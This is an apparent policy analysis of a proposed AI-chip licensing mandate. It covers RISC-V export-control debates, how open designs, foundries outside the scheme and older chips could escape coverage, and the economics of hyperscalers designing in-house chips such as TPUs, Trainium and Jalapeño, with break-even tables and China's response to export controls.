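Meta's second-generation MTIA chip works this way. It has a grid of 64 processing elements, each with two RISC-V cores and several units built for fixed tasks such as multiplying matrices. One of the two cores can also do arithmetic on long rows of numbers. By Meta's figures, the matrix units perform 354 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and the RISC-V cores that do this arithmetic perform about 11 trillion, or 3% as much. On their own, those cores would have a TPP of about 88.

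Tenstorrent puts five small RISC-V cores in each of its main processing units to direct the arithmetic and move data. Nvidia has used RISC-V controllers in its GPUs for years. A rule that singled out "RISC-V chips" would therefore cover a large part of the AI chip market and many harmless controllers, but would miss accelerators that don't use RISC-V.

A few designers have built AI chips that do their main calculations on RISC-V cores. Esperanto, for instance, put more than a thousand of these cores on one chip. The TPP formula counts that arithmetic too, so a mandate based on performance would need no special provision for RISC-V.

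### Calls to restrict RISC-V

American lawmakers have a different worry about RISC-V, that China could use it to depend less on Western designs. In October 2023 Representative Mike Gallagher wanted to require American companies to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V, according to *US China tech war RISC V chip technology emerges as new battleground*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Representative Michael McCaul threatened legislation if BIS didn't act, and Senators Marco Rubio and Mark Warner also called for stronger controls.

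Calista Redmond, then head of RISC-V International, which maintains the specification, replied that open standards benefit the whole industry. She compared RISC-V to Ethernet and USB (Tech Wire Asia's *Do RISC-V restrictions signal the failure of the US export controls* (2023)). A SiFive executive compared a restriction to a ban on working on the internet.

The legal objection is stronger than the comparison with USB. RISC-V International moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, and CSET concludes that BIS can't stop it from publishing standards or admitting Chinese companies. BIS could restrict what American companies contribute, but Chinese companies already have the published specification, and development would probably continue without American contributions. CSET also warns that startups might incorporate abroad to avoid such a rule.

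Something similar went wrong in 2019, when US controls on Huawei drove US companies out of important telecommunications standards bodies. BIS later had to make an exception so they could return.

Warner raised the subject again in a September 2025 letter to the head of BIS. Warner (2025) wrote that Chinese companies made up nearly half of RISC-V International's board, including Huawei and Phytium, both on the US list of restricted companies. He urged BIS to consider using its "deemed export" authority, under which giving controlled technology to a foreign person can count as an export even if nothing crosses a border. He also wanted guidance for American companies on taking part in open-source projects.

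Warner acknowledged that RISC-V is very promising for American chip designers, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has historically treated most open-source technology as outside its rules. BIS doesn't appear to have restricted RISC-V work since his letter, and it doesn't mention RISC-V in its summary of the November 2026 rule.

None of these proposals would add a licensing block to any chip. They could also make a mandate harder to carry out. A standard block could be based on OpenTitan or Caliptra, open roots of trust that both use RISC-V processors, and American engineers would need to be free to work on them with engineers elsewhere.

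### Whether open designs defeat a mandate

If somebody publishes a complete AI accelerator design with a licensing block in it, anyone could download the code, delete the block and adjust the surrounding circuits. No law could reliably prevent this, since they might do the editing on a laptop in any country.

After deleting the block, the design's owner would still be far from having a working data centre. They would have to produce a layout for a particular foundry, pay millions of dollars for masks, and buy high-bandwidth memory if the design needed it. Under a mandate, the foundry would then have to refuse the order because the layout had no design certificate.

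Google and Nvidia could delete a block from their own private designs today, so leaving one out doesn't require an open design. They also have far more experience turning a design into a fast chip. Open designs mostly increase the number of people who could try. This makes the foundry's check more important, but those people would still need a foundry to make their chips.

The check works only if every capable foundry applies it, including to small customers. Huawei got its dies from TSMC through Sophgo, a designer that TSMC was allowed to serve. In a letter that Tom's Hardware covered in August 2026, Representative John Moolenaar complained that it had become unclear whether TSMC could export unpackaged advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks in the January 2025 rule. A new company with an edited open design and a harmless description of its product could benefit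 from such a gap. A mandate should require a certificate or a confirmed exemption for any large advanced die, whatever the customer calls it.

Foundries outside the scheme are a more serious problem. SMIC, China's largest foundry, already makes AI chips for Huawei and has no reason to obey an American mandate. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026. If each is two thirds as fast as an H100, they would equal 400,000 H100s, or 2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is twice what a 99% cut could leave running. RISC-V has little to do with this, because Huawei has its own accelerator design and would be outside the mandate even without open designs.

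Open designs could matter more to SMIC customers that lack engineers like Huawei's. These customers would save some design work but would still compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited advanced capacity, which American controls on chipmaking equipment make hard to expand.

Older factories are far more numerous than advanced ones, and a mandate that covered only advanced processes would leave them out. Google's first TPU used a 28-nanometre process and had a TPP of about 730. About 22 of them would match one H100 in raw arithmetic, but at their rated power they would use some 1,650 watts, against 700 for the H100, and their combined memory speed would be less than a quarter of the H100's. A modern 28-nanometre design could improve on that, so the limit on whole facilities should include such chips, but they would be a poor way to run large language models during a pause.

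Reprogrammable chips are the only case in which someone can use an edited design without ordering a new chip, because the user loads the circuit onto hardware that is already on sale. Matching an H100 would take about 14 of Intel's Stratix 10 NX chips running at their maximum speed, and a general open design would probably run well below that. A facility limit would also apply to a large installation of these chips, if inspectors could find it.

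An international pause agreement would have to include China, because its foundries could otherwise supply unlicensed chips indefinitely. An open licensing block would help, because Chinese engineers could adapt it to SMIC's processes themselves, which they could not do with a secret American one.

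## Would a mandate push large buyers to design their own chips?

A mandate could lose coverage by changing what buyers order. The argument has four steps:

1. The mandate makes merchant chips more expensive or less dependable.
2. In-house chips avoid some or all of that burden.
3. Large buyers can replace merchant chips with in-house ones.
4. The mandate therefore covers a shrinking share of the world's AI compute.

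The legislature decides whether the mandate covers in-house chips when it chooses what triggers the duty. A duty triggered by export or sale would miss most of them, while one triggered by the foundry order or by operation would cover most of them. Whether a mandate would push large buyers to design their own chips also depends on what chips cost and how quickly buyers can switch.

### When designing a chip pays

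Suppose a company needs *N* chips. Buying them costs *N* × (*p* + *m*), where *p* is the merchant price and *m* is the burden the mandate adds to each merchant chip. Designing them costs *F* + *N* × (*c* + *k*), where *F* is the fixed cost of the design, *c* is the unit cost of an in-house chip with the same performance, and *k* is the mandate's burden on that chip. The two totals are equal when

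N = F / (p + m − c − k)

A company that needs more chips than this saves money by designing its own. The illustrative figures below assume that *F* is $500 million, *p* is $25,000 and *c* is $5,000.

| Case | m | k | Break-even N |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | $0 | $0 | 25,000 |
| A $1,000 burden on merchant chips only | $1,000 | $0 | about 23,800 |
| A 10% chance that a pause makes a $25,000 merchant chip worthless | $2,500 | $0 | about 22,200 |
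| The same risk for both kinds of chip | $2,500 | $2,500 | 25,000 |

When in-house and merchant chips face the same risk of being halted, the mandate drops out of the formula. Owners lose as much computing from a halted in-house chip as from a halted merchant chip, however little the in-house chip cost to make.

Even if the mandate adds costs only to merchant chips, the threshold for designing chips in-house changes little. Without a mandate, the company already saves $20,000 on each chip it designs for itself, and adding $1,000 to the cost of a merchant chip raises that saving by only 5%.

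### Reported prices and design costs

The illustrative prices are close to those reported for Nvidia's H100 generation. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia told investors in late 2025 that it had sold 4 million of these chips for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Google pays $12,000 for a seventh-generation TPU, which works out to about $5,150 for the computing power of one H100. By one analyst estimate, Amazon's Trainium2 costs about $4,000, or about $6,000 for the same computing power.

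Buyers now compare in-house chips with newer merchant ones. The table uses Epoch AI's prices and speed ratings, treats the seventh-generation TPU as the in-house alternative, and keeps *F* at $500 million.

| Merchant chip | Price | TPU cost for the same rated speed | Break-even N | Break-even N with a $1,000 merchant-only burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | $5,150 | 25,200 | 24,000 |
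| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | $13,000 | 20,800 | 20,000 |
| AMD MI350X | $23,500 | $12,000 | 43,500 | 40,000 |

A company that wants to leave Nvidia can buy from AMD instead of designing its own chip. Because AMD charges less, the company would save less by designing a chip, and the break-even volume is about twice as high as for the B200. The $1,000 burden lowers that volume by 8%, compared with 4% for the B200. A mandate would therefore have a larger proportional effect on the break-even volume if competition pushed merchant prices down.

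The design cost is less certain than the prices. Industry sources cited in Reuters' *Anthropic to build in-house chip design team for Claude, hire engineers* put it at roughly half a billion dollars for an advanced AI chip. Cherney and Hu's *Anthropic in talks with chip start up MatX* reports hundreds of millions for a single generation, so a company pays again each time it replaces its design. Sending a finished design to the foundry costs tens of millions and typically takes about six months, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters*, and a company may have to do it again if the first chips don't work.

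Some programmes never produce a competitive chip. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, write that Meta's and Microsoft's efforts have not succeeded despite years of work. If half of all designs failed, the expected cost of a successful one would be $1 billion, and the break-even volume in the first example would double to 50,000. A $1,000 burden would change the break-even volume far less.

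### What a licence would add to the cost of a chip

The licensing block would add very little to the cost of each chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the logic dies at less than 15% of the total, or under $960. If Petrie's scattered blocks raised that cost by 0.5%, in proportion to the transistors they would add, the increase would be less than $5. A $5 million evaluation, spread over a million chips, would add another $5. Operating the licensing system would add more, but $1,000 a chip is a generous allowance.

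Nvidia could also absorb the burden. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If Nvidia cut a $37,000 price by $1,000 to keep its customers, and cut all its other prices by the same percentage, its margin would fall to about 74.1%. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia already expects a margin of 71–72% in the next quarter.

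The risk of a pause is a more serious burden, and $2,500 may underestimate it. If most of the world's AI chips stopped, computing would become scarce, and a chip that still ran might do work worth several times its usual value. If that work were worth $125,000 instead of $25,000, a 10% chance of a pause would give an exempt in-house chip an expected advantage of $12,500 over a merchant chip, and the break-even volume would fall to about 15,400.

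That calculation assumes that the government would let exempt chips run. It could order American hyperscalers to switch off their chips, whether or not the chips had a licensing block. If buyers expected a 50% chance of such an order, the advantage would be $6,250 and the threshold about 19,000. A pause of one or two years would also take up only part of a chip's useful life. These probabilities are guesses, but they suggest that a buyer's beliefs about a pause would matter much more than the cost of the licensing hardware.

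### Buyers already past the threshold

The largest buyers need far more chips than any of these break-even volumes. Epoch AI estimates that Google bought about 2 million sixth-generation TPUs in 2025. At Epoch's prices, the same rated computing power in Nvidia B200s would have cost nearly $20 billion more. Even if that figure is several times too high, Google didn't need a mandate to make designing its own chips worthwhile. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips also far exceed the break-even volumes.

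OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a more recent example. OpenAI aims to run 10 gigawatts of computing on its custom chips by 2029, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Each Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, so 25,000 of them would draw 17.5 megawatts, less than 0.2% of that target.

Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was building a chip design team, in response to what Reuters describes as a shortage of chips. Cherney and Hu report that it plans to buy $36 billion worth of Google's AI chips. Even at $36,000 each, three times what Google pays for a TPU, that sum would buy a million chips.

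These companies have had several reasons to design chips, none of which depends on licensing:

- **Bargaining power.** In early 2025 OpenAI saw its chip mainly as leverage in negotiations with suppliers, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Decoder.
- **Supply.** Nvidia said in August 2026 that its processors would be in short supply through 2027.
- **Power.** OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems on three models. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory and note that Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are a fairer comparison. Jalapeño still came out ahead on work per watt, but the two were about even on work per dollar.
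- **Control.** Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, argues that companies that want to lead in AI should not rely on somebody else's GPU. Broadcom profits when they take that advice.

A merchant-only mandate would give large buyers another reason to design their own chips, but it would change the decision only for companies near the threshold where designing becomes cheaper than buying. In the illustrative example, a burden of $2,500 per chip affects companies that need between about 22,200 and 25,000 chips. A company of that size would have had little more than 0.1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and eight of them together would have had 1%.

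Falling design costs could lead many more companies to design their own chips. OpenAI used its own models to speed up Jalapeño's design, and Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI credits AI with shrinking the chip's matrix units by 10%. If AI tools cut the cost of a design from $500 million to $100 million, the break-even volume would fall from 25,000 chips to 5,000, even without a mandate.

### How many chips to make in-house

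Once a hyperscaler has designed a chip, it has already spent the design cost *F*, which no longer affects how many chips it orders. The company then compares the cost of one more in-house chip with the cost of one more merchant chip. Hyperscalers still buy from Nvidia, which they would not do if only rated speed and price mattered.

Large buyers still buy many chips from Nvidia. Hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion (56%) of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for its latest quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips made up most of the AI compute that each of the big American hyperscalers except Google had acquired by the end of 2025. Many cloud customers have software written for Nvidia's chips, and some in-house chips handle only some AI tasks. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out that OpenAI remains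 highly dependent on Nvidia and others because Jalapeño isn't designed for training. OpenAI says it will keep deploying Nvidia's chips widely for both training and inference.

A merchant-only mandate would have its largest effect on work that could run on either kind of chip. Suppose Nvidia supplied 60% of new AI compute, hyperscalers bought 56% of that, and the mandate moved a tenth of their purchases in-house. The covered share of new compute would fall by 0.6 × 0.56 × 0.1, or about 3.4 percentage points. That is small compared with the share the mandate would miss from the start. But a 90% cut in compute could leave 10% running, and this shift alone would eventually use up about a third of that.

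Shortages limit how far large buyers could shift to their own chips. In-house designers buy advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory from many of the same suppliers as Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the combined spending on AI chip components by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon between early 2024 and late 2025. Nvidia has raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer, so it has reserved much of what its customers would need to replace it.

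Design-service firms might also take some of the benefit. Epoch estimates that Broadcom earns a gross margin of around 60% on TPUs, or about $7,000 per seventh-generation chip. If a mandate made Nvidia's chips $2,500 less attractive, Broadcom could raise its prices without losing customers. The hyperscalers would then have less to gain from switching.

### How quickly buyers could switch

A first in-house chip takes years to arrive in large numbers, even on a fast schedule. An ASIC designed from scratch typically takes one and a half to two years (Shilov, 2026, *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*). OpenAI went from initial design to a finished layout in nine months, helped by its own models and by Broadcom, which reuses parts of its designs for different customers (OpenAI, 2026). The layout was finished about 16 months after OpenAI began hiring the team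 in mid-2024. OpenAI plans to install the first chips by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the initial production to come late in 2027, more than three years after hiring began.

A regulator would therefore have time to close a gap before new designers could exploit it, especially if design-service firms had to report new projects.

Companies with a working design can move much faster than first-time designers, as Nvidia did when it modified the A100 for China. Google's purchases of sixth-generation TPUs rose from about 40,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to about 730,000 a year later, by Epoch's estimate. Google had to reserve factory capacity well in advance, but it didn't need a new design for each increase. If a mandate exempted in-house chips, Google and Amazon could start shifting work to their own chips years before a first-time designer had any to install.

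Their cloud customers could also move off merchant chips, without designing a chip or paying any of *F*. A company that needed 2,000 accelerators could rent TPUs from Google. It would have to adapt its software and find spare capacity, but that would cost much less than half a billion dollars. The make-or-buy model leaves out this option because it treats every buyer as choosing between a merchant chip and a new design. A mandate that exempted in-house chips could lose more coverage through rentals than through new designs.

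### Chinese chip design under export controls

No government has licensed AI chips in this way, so there is no direct evidence of how buyers would respond. The closest case is China, where American export controls have restricted purchases of Nvidia's best chips since 2022.

Chinese designers have grown quickly since then. Huawei's AI chip output rose from the equivalent of about 180,000 H100s in 2024 to 530,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Cambricon, a Beijing company that has SMIC make its chips, sold about 25,000 of its main AI chip in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025, while its average price rose by about a quarter in yuan. Its target for 2026 is 500,000 AI chips. Epoch thinks the American ban on Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 probably increased demand for Cambricon's chips. Within about a year, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China.

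Some of that growth would have happened anyway. Huawei's and Cambricon's combined output, measured in H100-equivalents, roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, while worldwide sales of AI compute have been growing 3.3-fold a year. The controls probably did more to change whose chips Chinese companies bought than to raise the total. China's share of the world's AI compute fell over the period to just over 5% at the end of 2025.

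Chinese buyers also paid heavily for domestic chips. Cambricon's chip sold for about $8,500 in 2025 and has roughly a quarter of an H100's rated speed, so an H100's worth of computing cost about $33,000. Nvidia B200s, which Chinese companies could not legally import, provided the same amount for under $15,000. Buyers who were cut off from the B200 accepted a much higher price for a substitute, which supports the view that the fear of losing chips in a pause would influence buyers more than a modest licensing cost.

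China's response to export controls is an imperfect guide to how buyers would respond to a mandate. An export ban takes the merchant chip off the market, whereas a mandate would let companies keep buying it and run it normally until a pause. Most Chinese buyers also switched to another merchant supplier. ByteDance, for example, bought about 20,000 Cambricon chips in 2024, around 80% of the total, though it and some other Chinese companies also design chips. The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry for its own reasons, and Huawei had designed AI chips before the 2022 controls.

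However, the Chinese figures are a poor guide to how fast large American buyers could expand production of their own chips, because Huawei had worse access to manufacturing. American controls limited Chinese designers' access to TSMC, advanced memory and chipmaking equipment, and Huawei relied on imported dies and memory for part of its growth. Google and Amazon can use the best factories in the world, so they could expand much faster than Huawei did if a mandate gave them a strong enough reason to switch.

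### Certification could favour established designers

Some effects of a mandate would discourage companies from designing their own chips. Certification is a fixed cost, so it raises *F*. A $5 million evaluation would raise the break-even volume in the illustrative example by only 1%, from 25,000 to 25,250 chips. A delay could cost much more. A company that planned to install 100,000 of its own chips a year and save $20,000 on each would lose $1 billion in savings if certification took an extra six months.

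Nvidia would face delays too, but it could sell an earlier certified product in the meantime. A first-time designer would have to keep buying merchant chips and might abandon its own design. Broadcom's existing customers would have an advantage over companies designing chips alone if Broadcom could reuse a certified licensing block in several designs.

These effects would increase the share of compute under the mandate, since fewer companies would leave merchant chips, and would also leave inspectors with fewer designs to study. But they would protect Nvidia from competition and let it charge more, which would make in-house design more attractive to the few companies large enough to afford it.

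### The incentive to seek exemptions

If an exemption saved $1,000 a chip, a large in-house designer that installed 2 million chips a year would save $2 billion annually. The right to keep running its chips during a pause could be worth far more. The company would therefore have good reason to lobby very heavily for an exemption. A startup with 2,000 chips would save $2 million and could not afford much lobbying.

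Hyperscalers could reasonably argue for an exemption because their chips stay in guarded buildings, they employ strong security teams, and they have little reason to let anyone smuggle hardware to China. The November 2026 export rule and the Chip Security Act already make similar allowances for American companies, and lobbyists could push to copy them into a mandate. But these arguments only address diversion to others, while a pause would restrain the hyperscalers themselves.

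Nvidia opposes kill switches altogether, but if a mandate were going to pass anyway, it would have good reason to insist that the mandate also cover in-house chips such as TPUs and Trainium. More than half of its data-centre revenue comes from hyperscalers, most of which could move some work to their own chips. Nvidia's support for equal treatment could be one of the better protections against an exemption for in-house chips.

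An exemption limited to chips that a company never sells would also discourage sales. Amazon already sees a choice between selling Trainium, which brings in money sooner, and renting it out, which can earn more over five or six years, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026). If only the chips Amazon sold needed a licensing block, renting would become more attractive, and more of the market would stay outside the mandate.

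In-house designers might find it easier to win a delay than an exemption, and a delay could weaken the mandate nearly as much. Suppose that merchant chips had to comply at once, in-house chips got two more years, and in-house chips supplied 40% of new compute. At present growth rates, about 91% of the world's AI compute at the end of the delay would have been added during it, so in-house chips built in those two years would make up about 36% of the total. Even if every later chip had a licensing block, that share would take another 13 months of growth to fall to 10%.
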